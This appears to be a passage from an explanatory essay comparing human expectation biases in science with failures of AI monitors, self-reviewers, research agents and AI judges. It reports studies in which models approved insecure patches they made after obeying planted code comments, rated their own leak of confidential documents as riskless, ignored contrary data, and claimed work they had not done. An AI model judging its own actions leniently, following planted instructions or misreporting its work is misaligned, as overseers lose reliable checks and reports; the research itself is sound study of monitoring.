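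The researchers had assigned the rats to groups at random, but the supposedly bright rats ran the maze faster and more accurately, according to Utne Reader's *Great Expectations*. Rosenthal thought this was because the students handled those rats more warmly, "like pets". If so, the students' expectations changed how the rats behaved, and the students may have recorded the performance correctly and been wrong only about its cause. Blondlot's colleagues, by contrast, reported changes that the rays could not have produced.

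The students could also have timed or scored the "bright" rats more generously. Having an assistant who didn't know the labels score the rats could correct for this bias, but not for the effects of handling, because the "bright" rats would already have learned more by then. To prevent that, the handlers must not know the labels either. Twelve students is a small sample, though Utne Reader reports that other scientists obtained the same result.

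### Guessing the rule behind 2-4-6

Expectations can also influence which evidence people collect. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. He told them whether each set fitted the rule. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) recount the results and repeat the experiment with AI models.

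The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who guesses that the numbers go up by two might try 8-10-12 and then 20-22-24, and hear "yes" both times, because both sets also fit the real rule. To find the mistake, the person has to try a set that the guess rules out, such as 1-2-3, and hear "yes" again. Only six of the 29 people were right the first time they announced a rule, although 21 eventually were.

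Wason measured this by dividing the number of tests that contradicted a person's current guess by the number that fitted it. The ratio averaged 1.79 for people whose first announcement was correct and 0.24 for everyone else, or about one contradicting test for every four that fitted. Psychologists have often cited the experiment as evidence of confirmation bias.

In 1987, Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out that trying cases one expects to fit is not always a bias. A test can refute a guess only if the answer differs from what the guess predicts. Whether that can happen depends on how the guess relates to the true rule:

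| | Guess | True rule | Test that fits the guess | Test that contradicts the guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule broader than guess | Up by two | Increasing | 8-10-12: "yes", as predicted | 1-2-3: "yes", which refutes the guess |
| Rule narrower than guess | Increasing | Up by two | 1-2-3: "no", which refutes the guess | 3-2-1: "no", as predicted |

When the true rule is narrower than the guess, only a test that fits the guess can refute it. Wason's participants did badly partly because his rule was very broad and his example suggested a narrower one. Their strategy of testing cases that fit their guess would work well in other situations. For example, a programmer who suspects that long file names crash a program should try some long names first, because most short ones will work whether or not the suspicion is correct.

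Blondlot tested cases in which his theory predicted no effect. He blocked the rays with lead, turned the prism the wrong way, and replaced it with a flat piece of quartz. Each time, he reported that the spark did not brighten. But he knew what he had changed and judged the brightness himself, so these tests could not reveal his mistake. Wason's participants, by contrast, received reliable answers but often asked uninformative questions.

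### Language models that test their own guesses

In a study published in April 2026, Jhaveri and colleagues had language models play 80 games like Wason's. Each game began with three numbers that fitted four rules, including the hidden one. In each of 45 rounds, the model stated its guess at the rule and then proposed three numbers to test, and a program reported whether they fitted the hidden rule. Another model turned each guess into a short piece of code, which the researchers ran to check whether the proposed numbers fitted the guess.

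The researchers tested eight models, three of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 11 versions. All 11 proposed more tests that fitted their guess than tests that contradicted it, and the ratio of contradicting to fitting tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. The versions found the hidden rule in 6 to 73% of games, and those with higher ratios tended to find it more often.

That correlation does not show that contradicting tests were the reason. When the three Qwen3 models could reason before answering, they solved 9 to 15 percentage points more games, but their ratios fell to less than half. Some of the hidden rules were also narrow, such as "all three numbers are cubes", and for these a test that fits the guess may be better. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledged Klayman and Ha's point but kept Wason's measure because most of their rules were broad.

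The researchers then tried two remedies that had helped people. In the first, they told the model to pick a feature of the previous example and test numbers with the opposite feature. In the second, they asked it to discover two rules, one for the numbers that fit and another for those that don't. The table gives the average share of games solved.

| Instruction | Six versions with reasoning | Five versions without reasoning |
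|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42% | 19% |
| Try opposites | 55% | 25% |
| Find two rules | 57% | 13% |

The study's main result, a rise from 42% to 56%, therefore applies only to models that reason. Both remedies also made most of these models write more before each answer, which alone could have helped. But QwQ-32B wrote 17% less when it had to try opposites and still improved from 50% to 59%, so extra reasoning is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

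Training can partly replace the instruction to try opposites. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on tests that the same models had proposed when given that instruction. The models then did about as well without the instruction as they had with it. They also improved at a different puzzle, working out which objects switch on a machine, though less than when they received the instruction for that puzzle. On the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, the smaller model's success rate after five retries rose from 33% to 60%. But it was told each time that its answer was wrong, a hint that a model checking its own work would not have.

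None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026. The results matter mainly for AI monitors that choose what to check, such as one that runs a program with different inputs to see if it fails. A monitor that only reads a finished transcript does not choose its evidence, but it can still misjudge what it reads, particularly if it did the work itself.

### An action in the model's own turn

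Developers often ask an AI model to check what it has just done. Asking in the same conversation takes the least computation, because the model has already processed the text. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, March 2026) showed that asking this way can make the model a worse judge.

The researchers had models write patches, or small code changes, for real software problems and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. The software's own tests showed which patches worked. In the first arrangement, the patch appeared in a fresh context, in the user's message, as material to review. In the second, it appeared as the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply.

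The researchers summarised the ratings with the AUROC, the area under the ROC curve described earlier. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The table gives the AUROCs for GPT-5's ratings of its own patches. The last column uses each AUROC to estimate the share of faulty patches the model would catch if its threshold wrongly flagged 10% of the working ones. The estimate assumes the standard model, in which the ratings of working and faulty patches follow two equally wide bell curves.

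| Where the patch appeared | AUROC | Faulty patches caught |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | about 98% |
| The model's earlier turn | 0.92 | about 76% |
| Same reply as the rating | 0.89 | about 67% |

The model's ratings of faulty patches rose more than its ratings of working ones, so it had become worse at telling them apart as well as more lenient.

The bias also affected judgments of danger. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the code that asked for insecure changes, and kept the patches in which the model had obeyed them. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when it was presented as their own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context but 0 when it had leaked them itself. Shifts this large in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

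Telling the model who had written the patch made little difference. In a fresh context, average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of 10 whether the prompt attributed the patch to the same model, another model or nobody. Shahriar's team found larger effects, but they described the authors as experts or beginners, which suggests something about the quality of the code. Moving the patch out of the model's own turn would therefore probably remove the bias, while deleting a statement such as "you wrote this" probably would not.

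Khullar and colleagues also varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the security risk of code, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. The model could recognise the risk in a fresh context, so these were expectation errors.

The bias was strongest when the model had produced the action itself. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as if they were its own, its AUROC remained 0.99. Developers often test monitors on a fixed set of examples from other models or people, and such a test could miss the bias. In some cases, including some simulated phishing emails and computer pop-ups, models were also more lenient towards actions they had not produced.

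Nobody has shown how a model recognises its own work in these conversations, or why that changes its judgment. Khullar and colleagues suggest that training models to behave consistently may contribute. Their tests used short, simple tasks and models from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the effect in newer models that work for hours is unknown.

### A model that rejected its own correct answers

Models are not always lenient towards themselves. When Khullar and colleagues presented ten models with essays by others as if the models had written them, seven judged the essays more harmful on average than in a fresh context. Tanveer reported a clearer case of harsh self-review in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (September 2026).

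Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 100 difficult mathematics problems and got 52 right. Three reviewers then accepted or rejected each solution. They were Gemini itself, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Meta's much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. When a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini received the criticism and could revise its answer once.

| | Same model | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 85% | 56% | 4% |
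| Right answers rejected | 35% | 2% | 0% |
| Final number correct | 58 | 64 | 52 |

Self-review caught the most wrong answers but also rejected 18 of the 52 right ones. By the formulas given earlier, its d' was about 1.5 and its c about −0.3, compared with 2.2 and 1.0 for gpt-oss-20b. So the model reviewing its own answers was more inclined to reject them than gpt-oss-20b was, and worse at telling which were wrong. The exact values for gpt-oss-20b are uncertain because it rejected only one right answer.

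Gemini kept its original answer after 15 of the 18 mistaken rejections and changed a right answer to a wrong one after the other three. The final score therefore understates how poor the reviews were. Mistaken rejections would matter more in a monitor whose rejections automatically block actions, because at this rate it would block about a third of the sound ones.

Tanveer's result is compatible with Khullar's. Tanveer's reviewers apparently received each solution as material to check, as in Khullar's fresh context, so when a model reviewed its own solution, the solution didn't appear as its own earlier turn. A fresh context can remove one source of leniency, but it can't make a model good at judging solutions to difficult problems.

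Several details make the comparison less certain. To save space, the reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, and a missing first half may have made the self-reviewer suspicious. About 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable, and Tanveer counted them as acceptances, which lowered both of its rejection rates. The improvement from 52 to 64 correct answers is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0005), but the difference between 58 and 64 could be (p = 0.238).

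It is also unclear whether gpt-oss-20b helped because it came from another model family or because it was better at this kind of review. Llama also came from another family, but its two rejections changed nothing, so a different family was not enough by itself. In Khullar's experiment, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both reached an AUROC of 0.99 on GPT-5's patches when the context was fresh, so a different family made no difference there.

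### How much a fresh context gains

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, March 2026) found a smaller benefit from fresh contexts. Song planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. The same model then looked for the errors, either in the session that had produced the work or in a new one. The table gives averages over repeated runs. Precision is the share of reported errors that matched a planted one.

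| Review | Errors found | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, only the finished work | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, first review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| New session, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

Review in a new session worked only slightly better than a single review in the same session, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). It worked clearly better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), although the two did equally well in one of the three runs. An operator who wants two reviews should probably run the second in a new session, but these results do not show that the first review needs one.

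Song first reported that the new session had a clear advantage over all three alternatives. In a revised version, Song withdrew most of that claim after finding that it depended on the first run. Song also excluded one run of the same-session reviews because its records might not be the model's unedited output. If that run were included, the new session would still appear significantly better than a single same-session review, so the conclusion depends on whether Song was right to exclude it.

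The experiment may understate the benefit of a fresh context, because the model had not made the planted errors. Khullar's team usually found little or no bias when the work came from somebody else. A model may be inclined to defend a faulty patch it wrote, but it has no such reason to defend an error that Song added later. Many errors also went unnoticed in every condition, and a fresh context can't help a model with errors it would miss anyway.

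A fresh context is still a sensible default for a model that checks its own actions. The model has to process the material again, but no second model is needed, and in Khullar's experiment a fresh context restored nearly perfect discrimination. Switching to another model is less certain to help and can use more tokens. In Tanveer's experiment, solving a problem took an average of 668 tokens without review, 2,207 with self-review and 3,511 with review by gpt-oss-20b. Llama's reviews doubled the number of tokens used without correcting any answers.

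## Ozone readings flagged as errors: how scientists treat anomalies

Blondlot expected an effect and reported one that did not exist. Scientists can also make the opposite mistake and blame their equipment for a real result that they did not expect. The best-known example concerns the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported a large loss of ozone in September and October above their station at Halley Bay. A NASA satellite had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since 1978, but NASA had not yet published anything about the loss.

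### The readings below 180 units

According to a popular story, NASA missed the Antarctic ozone loss because a computer discarded the evidence. *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a text for students from the Lawrence Hall of Science, repeats a version in which NASA told its computer to ignore readings outside the expected range. The mathematician Friedrich Pukelsheim had heard that a statistical method for discounting extreme values was to blame, and he asked NASA whether this was true. His *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990) printed the reply from Richard McPeters, who led NASA's Ozone Processing Team. McPeters wrote that the story came from a television interview in which a colleague who was not working directly on the ozone data gave a wrong answer.

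The satellite made about 50 million ozone measurements a year, and transmission errors and other faults were bound to spoil some of them. The software therefore flagged any value below 180 Dobson units as a possible error, but kept it. One hundred Dobson units would form a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at the Earth's surface. McPeters considered the flagging reasonable because nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983.

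*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) also gives a technical reason. The satellite measured ultraviolet light coming back from the atmosphere, and software calculated the amount of ozone from that light using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. The profiles covered totals from 200 to 650 units, and the software could not reliably process readings far outside that range.

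Processing ran about nine months late, so the team did not see the data from October 1983 until the summer of 1984. It then noticed a sudden increase in flags, within hours according to Bhartia and McPeters. The team first suspected a fault because the satellite was well past its one-year design life, but it soon ruled this out. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt adds in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017) that the readings from the rest of the world looked normal.

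The team next looked for a measurement from the ground and found only one, from the South Pole station. The station had a good reputation, and it reported about 300 units where the satellite data showed fewer than 180. That figure was wrong because the station's operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths of light. Halley Bay's readings would have supported the satellite data, but the British did not send them to the international archive.

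In October 1984 the South Pole station sent NASA new data, which agreed with the satellite readings. The NASA team submitted a summary of its findings in December for a conference in Prague the following August, and Farman's paper appeared in between. Because the software had kept the low readings, the team could process them again with profiles extended below 200 units. At the Prague conference, the team showed the first map of the ozone hole.

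NASA's satellite team might have learned of the British readings much earlier. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to another NASA centre, reporting values of around 200 units and asking whether satellites could confirm them. The centre passed the letter to a scientist who measured ozone from the ground, balloons and rockets, and there is no record that he contacted the satellite team. The team had not yet processed the data, so it could not have answered Shanklin then, but the letter would have been useful the following summer. Shigeru Chubachi also reported unusually low ozone at Japan's Syowa station in 1984, but few people noticed.

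Farman was more critical of NASA. In an interview for the British Library, which a reader quotes below Schmidt's article, he said that NASA had flagged about 70% of its data for one October without anyone looking at it. But he also said NASA knew about the low ozone by around January 1985, and the conference summary confirms that the team knew before his paper appeared. How quickly the team noticed is less certain, because the evidence comes from its own recollections. McPeters dated the processing to July 1984 in his letter and to June in the later article.

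Schmidt blames poor communication between research groups more than excessive trust in software, and the dates support him. But expectation still played a part. Scientists had predicted that total ozone would fall by about 1% per decade, so the standard profiles did not cover a much larger loss. The satellite team would not report its correct reading without confirmation because it looked strange, yet nobody seems to have questioned the incorrect South Pole reading at the time, which looked normal.

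### Unexpected results in molecular biology

Scientists often get results they did not expect. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in leading molecular biology laboratories, recording weekly meetings where scientists presented their latest work. *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004) analysed 12 meetings at three laboratories, covering 165 experiments and 417 results. More than half of the results (223) contradicted the scientists' predictions.

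After an expected result, the scientists usually moved on to the next experiment. When a result was unexpected, they tried to explain it, and at first they nearly always blamed a problem with the method, such as an incubator at the wrong temperature. The table shows how their explanations changed when the same result appeared again.

| | Blamed the method | Reconsidered the theory |
|---|---|---|
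| First appearance (223 results) | 88% | 12% |
| After repetition (84 results) | 39% | 61% |

The scientists' initial suspicion of their methods was often reasonable. Interviews after the meetings suggested that they blamed the method because they knew how often methods go wrong. They followed up 154 of the unexpected results, and 70 did not appear again. Some of the 70 may have been real effects that a change of method concealed, but many were probably mistakes. The scientists did not follow up the other 69, so they may have missed real effects among them.

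The rise from 12% to 61% does not show how much repetition itself changed the scientists' minds, because the results that appeared twice were a selected group and may have looked more convincing from the start. Fugelsang and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 32 students, who saw patients take a red or a blue pill and then feel happy or not. Some students' instructions described a plausible way for the red pill to improve mood, such as raising serotonin levels, while other instructions described a pill that only stopped bacteria from growing. Each student judged several such cases and rated how likely it was that the red pill caused happiness after 10, 20, 30 and 40 patients.

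A strong link between the pill and happiness raised the students' ratings less when the explanation was implausible. The difference was statistically significant after 10, 20 and 30 patients but not after 40, so the students seem to have given the unexpected evidence more weight as it accumulated. The explanation may still have had an effect at 40, which could be reasonable, because a claim that starts out less plausible needs more evidence.

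Dunbar's *How scientists think*, which analyses four meetings at one laboratory, gives a more favourable picture. The scientists discussed unexpected results much more than expected ones (176 exchanges compared with 23) and made little attempt to explain them away. Ten of the 18 unexpected results contradicted the scientists' hypotheses, and eight of those ten led to new hypotheses. Dunbar chose the laboratory because it had many unexpected results, so its members may have been more used to dealing with them than most scientists. He also found that scientists ignored unexpected results that came early in a project and contradicted only a minor assumption they had made to get the experiment working.

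*An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* (Chinn and Brewer, 1998) lists eight ways people respond to data that conflict with a theory: they may ignore the data, reject them, doubt whether they are valid, decide that the theory does not apply to them, put them aside for later, reinterpret them, adjust the theory slightly, or replace it. NASA's team doubted its ozone readings and then accepted them, which is very different from ignoring them, although Farman would have published first in either case.

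### When a fault is the better explanation

Doubting an anomaly is often the right decision. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that an instrument has a fault that would explain a strange reading, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the accepted theory is wrong in a way that would explain it. A fault is then 100 times as likely as a wrong theory. If several independent instruments give the same reading, a fault can explain it only if all of them are faulty:

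odds of faults to a wrong theory = (1/100)ⁿ ÷ (1/10,000)

where n is the number of instruments.

| Instruments that agree | Better explanation |
|---|---|
| 1 | A fault, by 100 to 1 |
| 2 | Neither, since the odds are even |
| 3 | A wrong theory, by 100 to 1 |

The calculation overstates the likelihood of faults in one respect, because it assumes that two faulty instruments would give the same wrong reading. But it also assumes that the faults are independent. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault that affects every instrument, such as a mistake in a formula they all use, a fault remains at least 10 times as likely as a wrong theory, however many instruments agree. For the same reason, thousands of low readings from one satellite are much weaker evidence than readings from several instruments.

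A normal reading from a second instrument has the opposite effect. If ozone really is low, the second instrument will read normal only if it is faulty, which has a chance of 1 in 100. If the first instrument is faulty, a normal reading from the second is expected. With these invented numbers, the South Pole reading would have raised the odds that the satellite was at fault from 100 to 1 to about 10,000 to 1. NASA's team could reasonably have concluded that the satellite was at fault, but it would have been wrong. It kept looking for a fault in the satellite data and accepted the data when it could not find one.

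In September 2011 physicists faced an anomaly that deserved even more doubt. The OPERA experiment timed neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, on their way from the CERN laboratory near Geneva to a detector in Italy about 730 kilometres away. They seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Relativity, which had passed every test for a century, forbids this. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star had reached the Earth within hours of its light. At the speed OPERA measured, they would have arrived about four years before it.

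The OPERA team spent months looking for a fault in its measurement of neutrinos apparently travelling faster than light, and it published the result partly so that others could look for one. In November 2011 it repeated the measurement with shorter pulses of neutrinos and got the same answer. But it was still using the same timing system, and early in 2012 it found a badly connected fibre-optic cable there. Another detector in the same laboratory then measured a speed consistent with that of light. OPERA's result had been highly statistically significant, but that calculation covered only known sources of error and did not account for the loose cable.

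Scientists can also carry such doubt too far. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw five-fold symmetry in a crystal's diffraction pattern. The accepted theory ruled this out because it assumed that crystals repeat regularly, which Shechtman's did not. Other scientists were hostile for several years. He received a Nobel Prize 29 years after the observation.

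### AI agents that leave results unused

An AI research agent is a model that plans an investigation, runs code or instruments, reads the results and decides what to do next. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (April 2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues tested how such agents treat what they find, using more than 25,000 runs with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in eight areas of science. Some tasks followed a well-defined procedure, such as simulating how a material melts. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, for example by adding chemicals to a simulated solution to identify the metals in it.

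The researchers then sampled traces, the records of what an agent wrote and did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, changes of belief or commitments to an answer, and marked which steps drew on which others. The researchers used these labels to count several patterns.

| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent obtained evidence and did not use it | 68% |
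| The agent never changed a belief | 71% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
| The agent changed a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
| The agent tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

The 68% therefore comes from the sample, not from all 25,000 runs. It is also a share of traces rather than of results, so a long investigation with one neglected result might count. Unused evidence was most common, at 82%, in the tasks with a set procedure, which the agents did best. Much of it was probably harmless, because an agent following the procedure correctly may have little reason to comment on each result. The 60% rate in tasks that required hypotheses is more worrying. Keeping a first hypothesis could also be harmless, since an agent had no need to change one that was right.

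The labels seem fairly reliable, even though Claude, one of the tested models, produced them. In a check of 25 traces, they agreed with people's labels 95.7% of the time. The study did not compare the models with human scientists on the same tasks, and the molecular biologists also did not follow up on 31% of their unexpected results.

The researchers inserted steps from a successful run into an agent's context and let it continue from there. The first one or two steps improved results in the procedural tasks, but in chemical analysis and in working out a molecule's structure, the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that developers will have to change how they train the models, although the study covered only three models, the oldest from 2024.

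Bisht and colleagues go further, arguing that an agent searching for better battery materials would discard a surprising measurement as noise. They cite an experiment in which language models extended known results but failed to notice anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. But their battery case is an illustration rather than a test, and they rely partly on Ríos-García's findings. The two papers share two authors, so they are not independent evidence.

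### Data left intact, withdrawn or reversed

A trace can show that an agent did not mention a result, but not whether the result influenced its answer. Researchers can test for that influence by changing the result and seeing whether the answer changes. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, October 2026) reports such a test, using 18 multiple-choice questions about real data on how active each gene was in many individual cells.

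The researchers prepared four versions of the data for each question. The first was the original, and the second had its cells and genes in a different order, which should not change the answer. In the third, they removed the evidence for the right answer, and in the fourth, they reversed it so that the data supported a different option. A calculation chosen in advance confirmed that each change had the intended effect. They also removed clues to the changes from the files, because one agent had worked out an early version of the test from a file name hidden in the data.

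One question was which of four genes scientists had used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in a hamstring tendon. The right answer was PECAM1. Zhang and Li withdrew the evidence by deleting that gene from the data. Claude Opus 5.5 noticed and wrote that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list", then chose PECAM1 as "the only option left". To reverse the evidence, they swapped the values for PECAM1 and PAX7, so that PAX7 appeared to be the marker. The answer was still PECAM1 in 11 of the 16 runs.

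Zhang and Li then calculated what they call evidence-grounded accuracy. A run counts only if it meets three conditions:

- The agent gives the right answer with the original data.
- With the evidence withdrawn, the agent changes its answer or states that the data cannot support one.
- With the evidence reversed, the agent gives the answer that the new data support.

The three Claude models averaged 95% ordinary accuracy but only 41% evidence-grounded accuracy. The table includes two GPT models and Biomni, a biology agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 5.

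| Agent | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Reported missing evidence | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 41% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 31% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 31% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 31% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 37% | 63% | 35% |
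| Biomni | 100% | not tested | 28% | 67% | 39% |

Reordering the data alone changed the answers no more often than rerunning the same test, so the agents were not just inconsistent. Because they could answer most questions from general knowledge, a high score on the original data is weak evidence of their ability to analyse it.

Haiku had the lowest ordinary accuracy and the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Part of its lead came from cases where it changed its answer when evidence was missing but didn't say that the evidence was missing. When Zhang and Li required an explicit statement that evidence was missing, every agent scored between 17% and 28%. The differences between agents are also uncertain because there were only 18 questions.

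### Noticing a change without acting on it

In 35% of the runs with evidence withdrawn, the Claude agents said the data were insufficient to answer the question. In 84% of those cases, they chose the original answer anyway. They had noticed the gap, so these were not perceptual errors.

The test's format was partly responsible, because it required a choice among four genes, and ruling out three is a sensible way to choose the fourth. Zhang and Li repeated the test with an extra option stating that the data were insufficient. The agents never chose it with the original data, but chose it in 57% of runs with the evidence withdrawn. The share of credit they received for the original answer fell from 77% to 31%. Like the flag in NASA's software, the extra option gave them a way to record doubt. It helped much less with reversed evidence, where the data supported an answer and the agents chose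 the new option only 6% of the time.

It is harder to say whether the agents were wrong to resist reversed evidence. In one question, Zhang and Li moved the readings for RHO, a gene known to be active in the eye's rod cells, to the cone cells. Sonnet found the gene most active in cones, decided that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated", and answered rods. Sonnet was right that something was wrong with the data. A fault in one file is far more likely than a mistake in such well-established biology, so the odds calculation above favours Sonnet's answer. The wording of some questions also favours the original answer. For example, scientists had used PECAM1 to identify the cells in the tendon, regardless of what an altered file showed.

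This defence applies to only some of the runs. Most agents that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict, so a reader would not have known there was anything to check. The agents also followed reversed evidence in only 67% of runs when the change was biologically ordinary, such as a different proportion of two types of cell, even though prior knowledge should have counted for much less in those cases. Sonnet at least reported why it doubted the data, so a scientist could have looked for the mistake.

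### Hiding the names of the genes

The agents might have resisted the reversed evidence because they could not analyse it well. Zhang and Li tested this by replacing the gene names in ten of the questions and their data with meaningless codes. The agents could still do the same calculations but could no longer recognise a famous gene. The table gives the averages for the three Claude models.

| | Real names | Codes |
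|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the original data | 94% | 91% |
| Accuracy without data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

Accuracy without data fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing, but accuracy with data hardly changed. The agents could therefore analyse the data, but with real names they often answered from prior knowledge instead. These were expectation errors, much like those of the image models that counted four legs on a five-legged dog. The GPT models' accuracy changed in the same way.

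Codes also remove useful hints about what a gene does, so prior knowledge may not explain the whole difference. With real names, the agents followed reversed evidence in 62% of the runs in which they had answered correctly without data, and in 57% of the other runs. If prior knowledge alone made them resist the reversed evidence, the first figure should have been lower than the second.

Hiding the gene names helped much less when evidence was missing. The agents still received 52% of the credit for the original answer, down from 79%, because they checked the three remaining genes and chose the fourth by elimination. Working scientists also could not hide the names throughout a project, because knowing what a gene does helps them judge whether a result makes sense. An agent could analyse coded data first and learn the names afterwards, as fingerprint examiners do under sequential unmasking,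 but Zhang and Li did not test this.

Zhang and Li tested four problems with artificial data, where general knowledge was of little use. When the data were reversed, the agents' answers changed correctly in 53% of cases, about as often as two runs on identical data agreed (47%). The main difficulty here was the analysis itself. In two of the problems, Zhang and Li scrambled the data so that the effect disappeared. The agents reported finding no effect, but never reported that the data could not answer the question.

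### Whether an AI judge catches it

Developers often use a second model to judge an agent's work. Zhang and Li gave two such judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, the question, the original correct answer, a shortened record of the agent's actions, and its final answer. They did not tell the judges that anyone might have altered the data. The judges scored each run from 0 to 10.

To measure whether the judges rewarded the use of evidence, the researchers calculated an AUROC for the runs on reversed data. This is the chance that a run that followed the data would score higher than one that did not. The last column shows the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the evidence was withdrawn.

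| Scorer | Chance that following the data scored higher | Change when evidence was withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key alone | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Opus 5.5, ordinary instructions | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, ordinary instructions | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Opus 5.5, told to check the evidence | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, told to check the evidence | 0.73 | 0.51 |

With ordinary instructions, both judges nearly always preferred the agent that had ignored the data. They were no better than a program that compared the answer with the key, although they could read the agent's statements about what was missing. In one case Zhang and Li removed the data for all cells from teeth with deep decay, then asked which gene was more active in those cells. Three agents from different developers each reported that the cells were absent but still gave the original answer from general knowledge. The Opus judge gave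 all three 7 out of 10.

As the judge, Opus also rated whether the agent's results supported its answer. That rating changed by 0.49 on average when the evidence was withdrawn, about twice as much as the overall score. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but Opus apparently detected some of the missing support and, like the agents, gave it little weight.

The new instructions required the judges to give a low score to any answer that the agent's own analysis did not support, even if it matched the original answer. Opus then gave the three agents in the tooth case 3 out of 10. When only the order of the data changed, its scores were at least as stable as before. So the judges could already recognise unsupported answers, but the ordinary instructions had led them to grade something else. The monitors in Xu's experiment similarly did much better when one sentence specified what they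 had to check.

An operator who used such a judge to detect unsupported conclusions would be misled, though the judges were arguably only doing their job. Anyone who is given a correct answer and asked to grade a response will compare the two, and this answer was wrong only because the researchers had secretly altered the data. The original answer influenced the judges much as the first examiner's verdict may have influenced his colleagues in the Mayfield case. Zhang and Li did not test judges that never saw the original answer, so it is unclear whether withholding it would work better than a warning.

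A second judge from another company would have added little. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.91, and both models made the same mistake under ordinary instructions. No person checked the judges' scores, and the judges saw only the first 1,200 characters of each message or output, so they may have missed some of the evidence.

The stricter instructions can also penalize reasonable doubts about data. The judge lowered its score from 6 to 2 for the run in which Sonnet decided that the RHO readings were mislabelled, even though Sonnet had found the conflict, reported it and given a plausible reason. A physicist who measured faster-than-light neutrinos and suspected a cable fault would also score badly by this standard. Telling the judge to score openly explained doubts separately from unstated ones might avoid this, but that change would need its own test.

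Each agent had to state whether the data supported its answer. After a reversal, agents claimed full support in 84% of the runs where they followed the new evidence and in 13% of the runs where they kept the original answer. These statements distinguished the two kinds of run better than the ordinary judges did. An operator could have a person check any answer for which the agent did not claim full support, although an agent that wanted to hide a problem could claim it falsely.

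A judge can also check claims against records of the work. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had nine AI agents each write 15 papers that followed up existing research. The judge, GPT-6-Astra, received the papers, the code, the logs and detailed questions based on conditions set by scientists. It failed 114 of the 135 papers on integrity, most often because they claimed work the agents had not done, did not match their own code, or gave numbers that contradicted the logs. The agents were also too lenient when checking their own work. GPT-6-Astra was one of the nine agents, and 11 of its 15 papers passed, more than any other agent's, so a different judge should repeat that comparison.

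## Which of these failures AI monitors share, and which they do not

AI monitors share some of the failures in the seven cases, at least in how they behave. For others, nobody has run an experiment close enough to tell. In the table, a match is close if researchers changed the same thing for people and models and measured the same kind of error.

| Case | Human failure | Main kind of error | AI result | Match | Remedies tested |
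|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorilla in a lung scan | Radiologists searching for nodules miss a large unexpected object | Perceptual, caused by a narrow task | Seven models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5: most leave out dangers that they report when asked openly (June 2026) | Partial: an omission does not show that the model failed to notice | Models: a second reviewer with an open question found all 24 omissions |
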